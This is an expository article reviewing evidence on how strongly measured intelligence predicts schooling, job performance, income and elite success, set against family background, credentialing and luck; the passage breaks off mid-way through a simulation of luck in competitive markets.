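# How far measured intelligence predicts income, leadership and power

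## What intelligence tests measure and how to read a correlation with success

An intelligence test is a set of mental tasks. Higher scores predict more years of schooling, more prestigious jobs and higher income. The sociologist Tarmo Strenze treats this link as beyond doubt in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015). Researchers still argue about how large it is, what causes it and whether it holds at the very top of society, where the people with the most money and power seldom have the highest scores.

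In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) matched Finnish conscripts' test scores with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The top 1 percent of earners were, on average, at the 80th percentile of ability. A similar study of Swedish military records by Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues found that higher ability goes with higher pay for most workers but not among top earners, according to a summary by Linköping University (2023). How surprising these findings are depends on what the tests measure and how correlations work.

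### What the tests contain

Many psychologists start from Linda Gottfredson's definition of intelligence as a very general capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly. Strenze adopts it too, but warns that some prominent researchers would reject it. On this view, intelligence is a potential to learn, as distinct from knowledge already acquired. No test measures this potential directly, so psychologists give people a battery of short tests with different kinds of questions and infer ability from their overall performance.

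Alfred Binet designed the first widely used intelligence test to identify elementary school pupils with an intellectual disability (Beaujean, Benson and colleagues, 2018, *A Misuse of IQ Scores*). Much of the best evidence on earnings comes from the Nordic armies, which for decades tested most young men at about the age when they left school. The Swedish battery that Lindqvist and Vestman (2009) used in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* had four parts: synonyms, inductions, metal folding (a spatial task) and technical comprehension. The Finnish test has three parts, each with 40 multiple-choice questions. One part consists of visual puzzles modeled on Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The other two are verbal and arithmetic, and Terviö notes that they partly measure skills students learn in school.

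Such batteries change slowly. Sweden introduced a new one in May 2025 with six subtests, two each for logical, verbal and visuospatial ability, according to the Swedish Defence University's *Follow-up of the enrolment test (I-test)*.

### Why the scores go together

People who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others, even when the tasks look unrelated. The British psychologist Charles Spearman first studied this pattern in 1904. Strenze cites John Carroll's later review of 460 data sets, in which tests of different abilities consistently tended to correlate positively.

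Spearman's explanation was a single general factor, which psychologists call general intelligence, or g. Statistically, g is the one underlying variable that best accounts for what the tests have in common. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports that g explained 38.9 percent of the variation in four short tests of memory, reaction time and attention, in a sample of 76,783 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Because g leaves much of the variation unexplained, the usual model today is a hierarchy. *Beyond Simple Averaging* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading version, which has g at the top, 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow skills below those.

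Some researchers doubt that g, the general factor of intelligence, is a single ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the issue with thermometers and economic indexes. Thermometers agree with each other because they all respond to one real thing, temperature. An economic index summarizes many numbers that move together, but it does not cause any company to do well. The general factor could be a common cause of test scores, like temperature, or only a summary of them, like the index.

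Scores on mental tests can correlate positively without a single cause in at least two ways. One is that any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes. The other, which van der Maas and colleagues call mutualism, is that abilities help each other grow. In their model, each ability develops toward a limit that varies from person to person, and the other abilities add to its growth, as when a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier. Even if the limits are unrelated, the abilities end up correlated. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* provides some evidence for this from a cohort of 785 people aged 14 to 25, many of whom took the tests again about a year and a half later. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary.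 The mutualism model fitted these changes better than a single general factor did.

Van der Maas and colleagues allow that all of these accounts could be partly true. The dispute hardly matters for predicting income, since a score that summarizes several abilities can predict it as well as a score that measures a single underlying one. It matters more for the claim that g causes success.

### Scales that rank people

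A raw score of 27 correct answers means little until one knows how other people did. To produce IQ scores, test developers rank the raw scores of people of the same age and convert each rank to the matching value on a normal distribution (a bell curve). *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* describes this procedure. By convention, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out scores are, is 15 (a few tests use 16). About 68 percent of people therefore score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score 130 or higher.

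The Nordic armies use a coarser scale, the stanine, which runs from 1 to 9 with a mean of 5 and steps of half a standard deviation. Ideally, the stanines from lowest to highest contain 4, 7, 12, 17, 20, 17, 12, 7 and 4 percent of the population. Everyone with an IQ above roughly 126 gets a 9, so very able and exceptional people receive the same score.

Both scales rank people relative to one another. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts them with inches and liters, where zero means none and 100 units are twice 50. Someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30 percent smarter than someone with an IQ of 100, and a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. According to *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Binet knew that his scale did not strictly measure intelligence but thought it was as good as a measurement for practical purposes.

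Two examples show how much the meaning of a score depends on the comparison group. The Finnish army kept its stanine borders fixed for years while conscripts' results slowly rose, and the average stanine reached 5.87. When the army apparently redrew the borders in 1996, the average fell to 5.17 from one test year to the next, although raw scores were still rising. Weber and colleagues asked 75 people with some training in psychology to rate a client who scored one, two and three standard deviations above the mean on three tests that correlate at 0.5. Most of them averaged the scores and answered 130. But few people do that well on all three tests, so the client ranks higher than the average suggests. Dividing the sum of the scores, 6, by the standard deviation of such sums, about 2.45, gives the correct IQ of 137.

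### What counts as success

Education is the easiest outcome to measure. Researchers count years of schooling or record the highest level completed. For occupation, they use scales that rank jobs by prestige or status. Income usually means a person's own earnings, and Strenze prefers to measure it on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal percentage changes. This keeps a few very large incomes from dominating the result.

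Wealth is what someone owns minus what they owe, so it reflects saving, investment returns and inheritance as well as income. Income records can miss much of it. The Finnish data cover wages and business income. Each wage in the top 1 percent is replaced with the median of that group, so a founder and a well-paid surgeon may look alike.

Leadership covers several things that need not go together, including who becomes the leader of a group, how productive the group is and how its members rate the leader. A person either holds political office or does not, and few do, so researchers mostly compare the average ability of officeholders with that of everyone else.

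### From a correlation to a percentile

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together in a given population. It is easiest to read in terms of expected rank. If ability and an outcome both follow the bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line, people z standard deviations above the mean in ability will average r times z standard deviations above the mean on the outcome.

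A person with an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the mean, at the 84th percentile. Strenze's average correlation between intelligence and income is 0.20, so this person's expected income is 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 58th percentile, compared with the 50th if there were no correlation. For education the average correlation is 0.56, which gives about the 71st percentile.

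Individual outcomes vary widely around these expectations. The spread of outcomes among people with the same score is √(1 − r²) times the spread in the whole population. At r = 0.2 this factor is 0.98, so people with identical scores differ in income almost as much as people picked at random. At r = 0.56 the factor is 0.83.

The rule also applies when estimating ability from success, which is the relevant direction for elites. People who are z standard deviations above the mean in success are, on average, only r times z standard deviations above the mean in ability.

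| Correlation (r) | Expected percentile on the outcome at IQ 115 | Average IQ of people 2 standard deviations up on the outcome | Average IQ of people 3 standard deviations up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 58th | 106 | 109 |
| 0.40 | 66th | 112 | 118 |
| 0.56 | 71st | 117 | 125 |

People three standard deviations above the mean in success are roughly the top one in 740. If success and IQ correlated at 0.2, these people would have an average IQ of 109. At that correlation, only about 3 percent of people in the top 1 percent for ability would also be in the top 1 percent for income. At a correlation of 0.5, about 13 percent would.

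Any moderate correlation would produce a good part of the opening puzzle. Terviö found the top 1 percent of earners near the 80th percentile of ability, and a correlation of about 0.4 would be enough to put them there, even with no ceiling on the usefulness of ability. (That correlation is higher than Strenze's 0.20, probably in part because Terviö averaged earnings over eleven years and weighted the subtests to predict earnings as well as possible.) In a real plateau, average ability would stop rising with income where the rule implies it should keep rising.

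### Correlation and slope

The slope is how much an outcome changes, on average, for each unit of ability. For example, Lindqvist and Vestman found that one standard deviation of cognitive ability was associated with about 5 percent higher wages among Swedish men, after they adjusted for factors such as family background, education, work experience and a psychologist's rating of personality. A correlation also depends on how much other factors affect the outcome.

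The correlation between ability and income can be weak even when ability raises income substantially on average. Suppose that in a hypothetical town each standard deviation of ability adds $5,000 to annual income, and all other influences, including luck, spread incomes out with a standard deviation of $10,000. The correlation is 5,000 / √(5,000² + 10,000²), or 0.45. If the spread from other influences doubles to $20,000, the correlation drops to 0.24, but each standard deviation of ability still adds $5,000. A weak correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that ability is of little use, because the average gain can still be large if incomes vary a lot for other reasons.

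### Unreliable measures and narrow samples

Published correlations are often lower than the relation researchers want to measure, for two technical reasons. The first is unreliability. People who retake a test some months later do not get exactly the same score, and the correlation between the two sittings is the test's reliability. Strenze uses an average of 0.83 for intelligence tests. *The reliability and validity of the Danish Draft Board Cognitive Ability Test* gives 0.77 for the Danish draft test. Measures of outcomes are also unreliable, since people misreport their schooling and pay.

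To correct for measurement error, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Strenze's raw average correlation for education is 0.48, and the reliabilities are 0.83 for intelligence tests and 0.89 for self-reported education, so the corrected correlation is 0.48 / √(0.83 × 0.89), or 0.56. This estimates how strongly ability and education would correlate if both were measured without error, and it is higher than the correlation found with actual test scores.

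Strenze's reliability for income, 0.83, comes from asking people the same question twice a few months apart, so the correction accounts for faulty reports but not for unusually good or bad years. Averaging income over many years, as Terviö did, reduces the effect of those years. Lindqvist and Vestman point out that error can also push an estimate up: when an analysis includes two correlated traits, noise in the measure of one inflates the apparent effect of the other.

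The second reason is range restriction. Suppose a company hires mostly high scorers, so that ability among its staff has only two-thirds of the spread it has in the population. Everything else that affects their pay varies as much as before, so ability accounts for less of the differences, and the correlation falls even if the slope is the same. The standard correction, which Quantargo's *range.correction*, a reference page for the programming language R, lists as Thorndike Case 2, is

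R = r(S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²(S/s)²)

where r is the correlation in the sample, R is the correlation in the population, and S/s is the population's spread divided by the sample's. With an observed correlation of 0.25 and S/s = 1.5, the top line is 0.375 and the bottom line about 1.04, so R is about 0.36.

The formula assumes that the slope and the scatter around it are the same outside the sample as inside it. That is a strong assumption for an elite, where the dispute is often about whether the slope changes. Strenze avoided the problem by leaving out studies of college graduates, single employers and single occupations, along with samples such as Lewis Terman's gifted children, who all had IQs above 135. Studies that compare chief executives only with one another could find almost no correlation between ability and pay even if ability strongly affected who became a chief executive.

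## The view that intelligence is a main cause of success at every level

Some researchers believe that intelligence matters far more to people's careers than its correlation of 0.2 with income suggests. The best known are the psychologists Linda Gottfredson, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, and Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, who wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994). They argue that intelligence helps in almost every job, helps more in harder jobs, and is therefore a main reason some people rise higher than others. Strenze notes that researchers who believe this usually also believe that IQ tests measure a real general ability and that genes strongly influence it. The argument about jobs does not depend on how strongly genes influence intelligence.

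### From complex work to better jobs

In *Why g matters*, Gottfredson (1997) describes g as essentially the ability to deal with complexity. Some jobs need little of it. A factory packer can learn most of the work quickly, and after that a fast learner has little to gain. An attorney keeps meeting problems that earlier cases do not fully cover, so learning quickly remains an advantage. In *g, Jobs, and Life*, Gottfredson (2001) cites military research in which experienced soldiers sometimes outperformed more able newcomers, but the newcomers overtook them after a bit more time on the job.

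Ability also affects which jobs people get. People tend to avoid work that is much too hard or too easy for them, and schools and employers screen them. In data from one widely used hiring test, the median IQ was about 87 among applicants for packing jobs and about 120 among applicants for attorney jobs. An occupation's average IQ correlates at 0.8 to 0.9 with its prestige.

That last figure compares averages, so it doesn't show how much people in the same job differ. The middle half of applicants for a typical job span 15 to 20 IQ points. *More than general intelligence*, a paper on cognitive abilities and class structure, reports that just over 20 percent of IQ variation lies between occupations, which leaves most of it among people who do the same work.

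Sorting alone doesn't show that better jobs need more intelligence. As many sociologists have pointed out, employers might simply like having clever staff, perhaps because it makes them look good. Gottfredson's answer comes from job analysis, in which specialists rate what each job demands. In ratings of most US occupations from around 1970, the main difference between jobs was their overall complexity, which correlated more closely with compiling, combining and analyzing information than with copying it. In a separate analysis of 140 petrochemical jobs, "judgment and reasoning" best distinguished them. These ratings only cover what jobs seem to demand, so the case also needs evidence that abler people do the work better.

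Schmidt and Hunter think this evidence is very strong. In *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), they conclude that ability predicts both the level of job people reach and how well they perform in it, and that it does so better than any other trait and better than job experience.

Gottfredson adds that small advantages can accumulate. No single question on an IQ test measures g well, but g slightly affects the answer to every question, while other influences mostly cancel out over the whole test. A career may work the same way. Gottfredson's example is Project 100,000, which from 1966 brought men with IQs of roughly 80 to 85 into the US military, although their scores would normally have disqualified them. They had to pass the same hurdles as other recruits, including basic training, job training and several periods without a discharge. Suppose that 95 percent of one group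 and 90 percent of another pass each of six hurdles. The groups differ by only five points at any one hurdle, but about 74 percent of the first group will pass all six, compared with 53 percent of the second.

### The Bell Curve

Herrnstein and Murray applied similar reasoning to American society. They argued that over the 20th century, universities and employers became much better at finding able people whatever their family background, and that the economy came to pay more for mental work. They believed this had created a "cognitive elite" whose members study, work and marry among themselves, while people with low scores increasingly fall behind.

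The main evidence in *The Bell Curve* was a US survey that had followed more than 12,000 young people since 1979 and included scores from a military entrance test. Among white Americans, these scores predicted adult poverty better than an index of the parents' education, income and occupation did. Most of the controversy over the book concerned its chapters on race, but the argument about success does not rely on them.

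The book built on an argument that Herrnstein had made in the 1970s. If mental abilities are partly inherited, and if success depends on them, then social standing will partly reflect inherited differences. Equal opportunity would strengthen this effect by removing other causes of differences in standing. The argument's weak point is the premise that success depends on mental ability. If it does so only modestly, more equal opportunity might leave luck and personality as the main causes of the remaining differences.

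Supporters also point to siblings, who share a home but often differ in ability. According to Gottfredson, siblings differ by an average of 12 IQ points, compared with 17 for strangers. She reports that these gaps are associated with differences in adult outcomes almost as large as those in the general population. Murray later compared siblings from intact families that were not poor, and found that those with below-average scores were much less likely to finish college or have high earnings than their siblings with average scores. Siblings can still differ in health, personality and how their parents treat them, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of intelligence.

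### Why the raw correlations might be too low

People who hold this view have several reasons to think that the usual correlations understate the effect of ability. A single year's income is noisy, and studies of young workers miss their later earnings. A future surgeon of 25 may earn less than an electrician of the same age, which lowers the correlation in these studies. Gottfredson reports that the correlation between IQ and earnings rises with age, from about 0.2 to 0.4.

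Range restriction also lowers correlations in studies of people who do the same job. Gottfredson notes that sorting into jobs makes the effect of ability hard to see in daily life too, because people rarely see a doctor and an electrician attempt the same task.

Statistical adjustments can also hide part of the effect. If intelligence raises pay mainly by helping people get through school, a study that compares only people with the same schooling will find little effect. Gottfredson argues that adjusting for parents' status is also misleading, because able parents do well and pass on some of their ability. But if rich parents raise their children's test scores in other ways, leaving out the adjustment would exaggerate the effect of ability.

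These points justify a higher estimate than the raw correlation, though not a very high one. Gottfredson calls high g a "big but not decisive advantage" in getting ahead, and thinks it is larger for education than for income. If the complexity argument is right, ability should matter most at the top of society, where the work is presumably most complex. Supporters point out that even among exceptionally gifted children, later achievement rises with test scores.

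### How well ability predicts job performance

Studies of job performance are central to this view because they directly test whether more intelligent people do their jobs better. Rich parents can help someone get a job, but they cannot do much to help that person read a map or repair an engine. Psychologists usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and they call the correlation between these ratings and scores on a hiring test the test's validity.

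In 1984, John Hunter and Ronda Hunter put the validity of ability tests at about 0.5. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review gave 0.51 and became the standard reference. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, count more than 6,500 citations of the 1998 review. They also restate the result of their 2022 reanalysis, which lowered the estimate to 0.31.

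The two figures differ mainly because of the correction for range restriction. Companies test a hiring method in two main ways. In a predictive study, they test applicants and later check how those they hired perform. In a concurrent study, they test their current staff. Range restriction can be severe in a predictive study if the company uses the test scores to hire. In a concurrent study, the staff usually got their jobs for other reasons, such as a good interview, so range restriction will be severe only if those reasons are closely related to the test.

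Sackett and colleagues calculated that range restriction doesn't matter much until the correlation between the test and the actual basis for hiring reaches about 0.7. Correlations between different kinds of hiring methods are usually below 0.5. About 80 percent of the studies in meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) are concurrent, but researchers had applied correction factors from predictive studies to all of them. Sackett and colleagues made no correction for range restriction where they had no sound basis for estimating it, and for ability tests they corrected only for unreliable ratings.

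A newer meta-analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), found an even weaker relation. It covers 40,740 people in 153 samples from this century. It corrects for unreliable ratings and, in predictive studies only, for range restriction.

| Estimate | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | not given | 0.51 |
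| Sackett and colleagues (2022), mostly older data | about 0.24 | 0.31 |
| *A Contemporary Look*, 21st-century data | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The observed value of 0.24 is 0.31 × √0.60, where 0.60 is the reliability that Sackett and colleagues used for ratings. Someone at the 84th percentile of ability would on average be at about the 69th percentile of performance if the correlation were 0.51, the 62nd if it were 0.31, and the 59th if it were 0.22.

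### The replies

Defenders of the older figure object that missing information about range restriction does not mean there was no restriction. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, point out that the spread of ability scores among employees is typically only about 70 percent of the spread among applicants. They would estimate the applicants' spread from national norms for job applicants, adjusted slightly downward, rather than assume there was no restriction.

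Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, focus on the data behind the 0.5 figure. These came from the US Employment Service, which had given its General Aptitude Test Battery to workers in hundreds of jobs. Hunter had the spread of scores in each sample and compared it with the spread across all jobs combined, rather than borrowing a correction from predictive studies. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that if the samples had a narrower spread, researchers should correct for that whatever the cause. They reject the idea that a cautious estimate is safer, since "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates".

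This is a good answer to the general objection, but Hunter's number has problems. He found that the spread of scores within jobs was about 67 percent of the spread across all jobs combined. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, repeated the calculation on newer studies with the same test and about as many people, some 38,000. They reduced the combined spread by 10 percent, because applicants for any one job vary less than the whole workforce, and found that the within-job spread was about 94 percent of the reduced figure. They also cite Salgado and Moscoso's 2019 reanalysis of the older studies, which implies 86 percent with the same adjustment. Hunter's 67 percent does not include that adjustment.

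The result depends on which value is used. Starting from 0.31, the formula in the previous section gives about 0.44 with Hunter's value, 0.35 with the adjusted 2019 value and 0.33 with the newer data. Defenders prefer a formula designed for indirect restriction, which gives higher results. But Hunter's value is the outlier, and without it a figure near 0.5 is hard to justify for applicants to a typical job.

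A larger correction may still make sense when assessing the claim that intelligence causes success. An employer wants to know how well a test works among applicants, but this claim is about everyone, including people who would never apply to be an attorney, and ability varies more in that larger group. However, nobody has seen how a representative sample of the population would perform as attorneys, so any such estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

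Ones and Viswesvaran also criticized the newer studies. They suspected that many came from researchers who wanted to show that some other test improved on predictions from ability alone, which might favor samples where ability predicted poorly. Sackett and colleagues checked an early version of the data and found no difference between studies that showed such a benefit and the rest. They suggest that the relation has weakened because there are fewer manufacturing jobs and because supervisors now give more weight to teamwork. Ones and Viswesvaran find this implausible, since work has become more complex and should therefore reward ability more. All these changes could have happened at once. In September 2025, Ones, Viswesvaran and Oh joined Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues on *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, a paper in favor of keeping such tests in hiring and admissions.

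### Whether complexity still matters

Gottfredson's theory holds only if ability matters more in complex jobs than in simple ones, however much it matters on average. The Employment Service data, as Ones and Viswesvaran present them, show this pattern clearly. Both corrected columns also adjust for unreliable ratings.

| Type of job | Observed | Corrected, direct restriction | Corrected, indirect restriction |
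|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Complex technical setup | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Technician and skilled | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semiskilled | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The observed correlation is more than twice as high in professional jobs as in unskilled ones, so the pattern does not depend on the disputed correction. Correcting only for unreliable ratings widens the gap. Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of 0.48 for ratings in complex jobs and 0.60 in simple ones. Using these values raises the correlations to about 0.46 for professional and managerial work and 0.17 for unskilled work.

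These studies are more than 50 years old, however, and the pattern might be weaker in recent data, where the average is lower. Recent results also vary from sample to sample. If the corrected correlations in *A Contemporary Look* follow a bell curve, their standard deviation of 0.11 puts the middle 80 percent between about 0.08 and 0.36. A sizable effect of complexity could contribute to this variation, but many other differences between the studies could also produce it.

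Supervisors' ratings may also miss some of ability's effect on performance. Gottfredson reports uncorrected correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for mid-level military jobs, and says that ability predicts performance best when researchers measure performance objectively, for example by having people carry out a task. Sackett and colleagues agree that ability is probably more important for technical tasks than for teamwork. They also regard ability as the best available predictor of how well people learn in lengthy training, although in 2023 they had not yet rechecked the training studies for the same overcorrection. So the first step of Gottfredson's argument, that abler people learn faster, has held up better than the claim that they become much better employees. For careers, the ratings may matter more than objective measures of performance, since supervisors often decide who gets a raise or a promotion.

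## The view that background, institutions and luck decide more

Even if abler people do better work, ability might explain little of who gets ahead. A correlation of 0.20 between test scores and income means that scores account for only 4 percent of the variation in income (0.20 squared). Many sociologists and some economists think that family background, how schools and employers select people, and luck matter more. Some also doubt that intelligence causes even this small correlation.

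Strenze distinguishes three explanations for the link between scores and success. Gottfredson's psychometric explanation is that intelligent people succeed because they are better at solving problems. According to the environmental explanation, a good home raises both test scores and adult success, so a high score is mostly a sign of a good start in life. According to the credentialist explanation, people with high scores succeed because schools and employers use tests to choose people, whatever the tests measure. Luck and early success could instead explain why people with the same score have such different outcomes.

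### Family advantage

Wealthy, educated parents can give their children better schools, a safer home and useful contacts. In *Success and Luck* (2016), the economist Robert Frank cites US survey data to show that these advantages can outweigh test scores. Children from low-income families who scored in the top quarter in eighth-grade math were less likely to graduate from college than children from high-income families who scored in the bottom quarter. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis have argued since the 1970s that the benefits of a privileged background go well beyond education. Looking back on that work, Bowles and Gintis (2002) wrote that the United States fell far short of equal economic opportunity.

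The main reply is that scores still predict success among people from similar families. Strenze cites studies that adjusted for parents' education, occupation and income, number of siblings, absence of a parent, and how much parents supported their children's education. Intelligence usually remained a significant predictor. Parents' income predicts a person's income no better than intelligence does, with an average correlation of 0.20 for each. Strenze argues that parents' status should be the stronger predictor if family advantage were the whole explanation.

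These adjustments don't rule out family advantage, because researchers measure it crudely. Two families with the same income and education can differ in wealth, contacts and how they raise their children. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, and *More than general intelligence* found that abilities in youth predicted later education, income and occupational status even between siblings. But most of the studies Strenze reviewed also found that family background predicts success among people with the same scores, so he concludes that both matter.

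The importance of family background may change with age. As children grow up, their intelligence scores become more stable and depend less on their parents' status. Over a career, the effect of intelligence on occupation and income grows, while the effect of parents' status shrinks. Strenze hypothesizes that intelligent people owe their success mostly to their background when they are young and mostly to their ability when they are older.

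### How much family income passes through IQ

Children of rich parents tend to become rich. In the United States, the correlation between parents' and children's incomes is around 0.4. Inherited intelligence might explain this, because clever parents earn more and have clever children, who also earn more. Bowles and Gintis estimated how much of the correlation comes from IQ and how much from several other factors.

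For each channel, they multiplied two numbers. One is the correlation between parents' income and the child's trait. The other is the effect of that trait on the child's own income, in standard deviations, among people who are alike in the other traits. For example, suppose that parents' income correlates with the child's IQ at 0.4, and that each standard deviation of IQ raises income by 0.1 standard deviations. IQ would then contribute 0.04 to the correlation between the two generations' incomes. Their results were as follows:

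| Channel | Contribution for earnings | Contribution for income |
|---|---|---|
| IQ, among people with equal schooling | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Schooling, among people with equal IQ | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Wealth | not included | 0.12 |
| Personality (fatalism) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Race | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.32 |

"The Inheritance of Inequality" (Bowles and Gintis, 2002) estimates how much several factors contribute to the correlation between parents' and children's economic status. IQ makes up a fifth of the explained correlation for earnings and an eighth for income. Wealth contributes three times as much as IQ to the correlation for income.

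The values in the IQ row are small partly because the schooling row includes any benefit of intelligence that comes through longer schooling. Adding the two rows gives 0.15 for earnings and 0.11 for income. These sums overstate the role of IQ, since rich parents also buy more schooling for children of average ability, but they give a rough upper limit within this method.

The IQ row also includes anything rich parents do to raise their children's scores, so it does not estimate genetic inheritance alone. The genetic part can be estimated from the heritability of intelligence, the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences, which Strenze puts at about half. Parents and children share half their genes, so genes alone would make their IQs correlate at about 0.25 (a bit more if clever people marry each other). If IQ correlates with income at 0.27 in both generations, inherited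 IQ contributes 0.27 × 0.25 × 0.27, or about 0.02, which is about 5 percent of the observed correlation of 0.4.

Critics think these inputs are too low. One post on the economics site Econlib objects that Bowles and Gintis took the effect of IQ from studies that seem to measure only a single, noisy year of labor income. Another points out that multiplying two low estimates gives a result close to zero, since 0.2 × 0.2 is only 0.04. Both objections are reasonable, but higher inputs don't change the result much. With a heritability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.4 between IQ and income, inherited IQ would contribute about 0.06. One of the posts also quotes a calculation for "IQ clones", whose IQs are identical to their parents'. If IQ correlates with income at 0.3, the clones' incomes would correlate with their parents' at only 0.09, less than a quarter of the observed figure.

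So inherited IQ probably explains only a small part of why rich parents have rich children. Because parents and children often differ in IQ, a high IQ can still raise a person's own income a good deal without making parents' and children's incomes much alike. It can also help people leave their parents' class. The second Econlib post quotes a study in which the father's class directly explained only 3 percent of the variation in occupational opportunities after an adjustment for ability. The same study described intelligence as the strongest single cause of class mobility yet identified, although most of the variation in mobility was unrelated to IQ.

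Researchers also disagree about which inherited traits affect success. Strenze cites research by David Rowe and colleagues, who found that the same genes influence intelligence and socioeconomic success. Bowles and Gintis accept that success is partly heritable but attribute this mostly to inherited characteristics other than intelligence, such as health and personality.

### Selection by tests and credentials

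American colleges have long admitted students based partly on SAT or ACT scores, which correlate strongly with IQ. This would link intelligence to college degrees even if intelligence didn't help students in college. Employers who hire based on degrees then extend that link to pay, and some also test applicants themselves.

There is little direct evidence of how much employers' use of tests contributes to the link between IQ and income. Strenze found only one published statistical study of the question, in which Tittle and Rotolo (2000) compared US states and found that IQ correlates more closely with income and occupation where employers test more. In an unpublished analysis, Strenze found a slightly stronger correlation between IQ and income among workers who had taken an IQ test for their current job, but the difference was not statistically significant. He warns that both studies had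 problems with their data.

One reply is that if the tests measure real ability, selecting people by score may only speed up their rise, since able people would often reach good positions anyway. The link between scores and job performance supports this reply. Hiring tests also can't explain much of why high scorers reach good positions in places where few employers use the tests. In the United States, employers have relied on IQ tests less since critics began attacking the practice in the 1960s. College admission is a stronger case for the credentialist explanation, because test scores directly affect who gets in.

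Institutions may also affect how much employers pay for the same skill. In a 2012 survey that tested adults in 22 countries, numeracy had the largest effect on income in the United States and one of the smallest in Norway and Sweden. Differences in how wages are set could be part of the reason.

### Success that attracts more success

Early success can lead to more success, whatever caused it. A young scientist who wins a prize gets better students and more grants, which make it easier to win the next prize. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. If it is strong, two equally able people can end up with very different levels of success because one was lucky early on.

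Talent and the advantage of earlier success would produce similar careers, since a talented person also tends to succeed early and keep succeeding. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records*, proved that for any model in which talent drives success, there is a model driven by earlier success that predicts the same records over time. Researchers therefore can't tell the two apart from success records alone.

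An experiment can, if it gives people early success at random. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues did this on four websites in a study published in 2014. Healy (2014), in *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*, describes the designs, and University College London's *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) gives the main results:

| Website | Random help | Later success | Without help | With help |
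|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation to 100 of 200 unfunded projects | At least one more donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating for some of 305 good reviews | Rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award for some of 521 highly productive editors | Another award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | A dozen signatures for 100 of 200 petitions | At least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

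The researchers chose at random whom to help, so differences in quality can't explain these gaps. On Kickstarter, projects that received a first donation from the researchers attracted an average of 2.49 further donations, compared with 1.11 for the others. Healy finds it especially important that this happened on websites that explicitly try to reward quality.

But the effect did not keep growing with the size of the initial help. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32 percent of projects without help attracted a donation, compared with 74 percent of those that started with one donor and 87 percent of those that started with four. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt and colleagues concluded that cumulative advantage alone may be unable to produce extreme inequality among people who start out equal.

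The petition result was also weaker than it appears from the percentages, because the difference in the average number of later signatures (2.32 with help and 1.74 without) was not statistically significant. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 400 petitions of their own, which started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Petitions with more initial signatures did attract more support, but only about one extra signature for every 150 initial ones. The researchers note that this measured only the influence of seeing that other people had signed. The experiment did not account for popular petitions also reaching more people.

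Birth dates provide some evidence that luck affects careers. InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth* (2016) reports that 40 percent of professional hockey players were born in the first three months of the year and only 10 percent in the last three. Youth teams group children by calendar year, so those born in January are the oldest on their teams and seem to keep an advantage. Children born in summer are often the youngest in their class, and a third fewer chief executives than expected were born in June and July.

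This evidence does not show that cumulative advantage matters more than ability. The experiments compared people whose work was of similar quality, so they did not measure how much more success better work would have brought. Outside experiments, able people are more likely to succeed early, and cumulative advantage would then magnify the effect of their ability. This is close to Gottfredson's argument that small advantages add up over a career.

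### Luck when many people compete

In his argument about luck, Frank accepts that people who make great fortunes are almost always very talented and hardworking. But many others are too, and in some markets only a few can win. When several companies sold tax software, for example, reviewers came to agree on which programs were best, and TurboTax ended up with almost the whole market. Rivals that were nearly as good went out of business.

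To show how much luck can matter in such a contest, Frank simulated one in which skill, meaning talent and effort combined, counts for 98 percent of performance and luck for 2 percent. A simplified version shows why the most skilled contestant often loses. Give 1,000 people a skill score and a luck score, each drawn at random from 0 to 100, and let

performance = 0.98 × skill + 0.02 × luck

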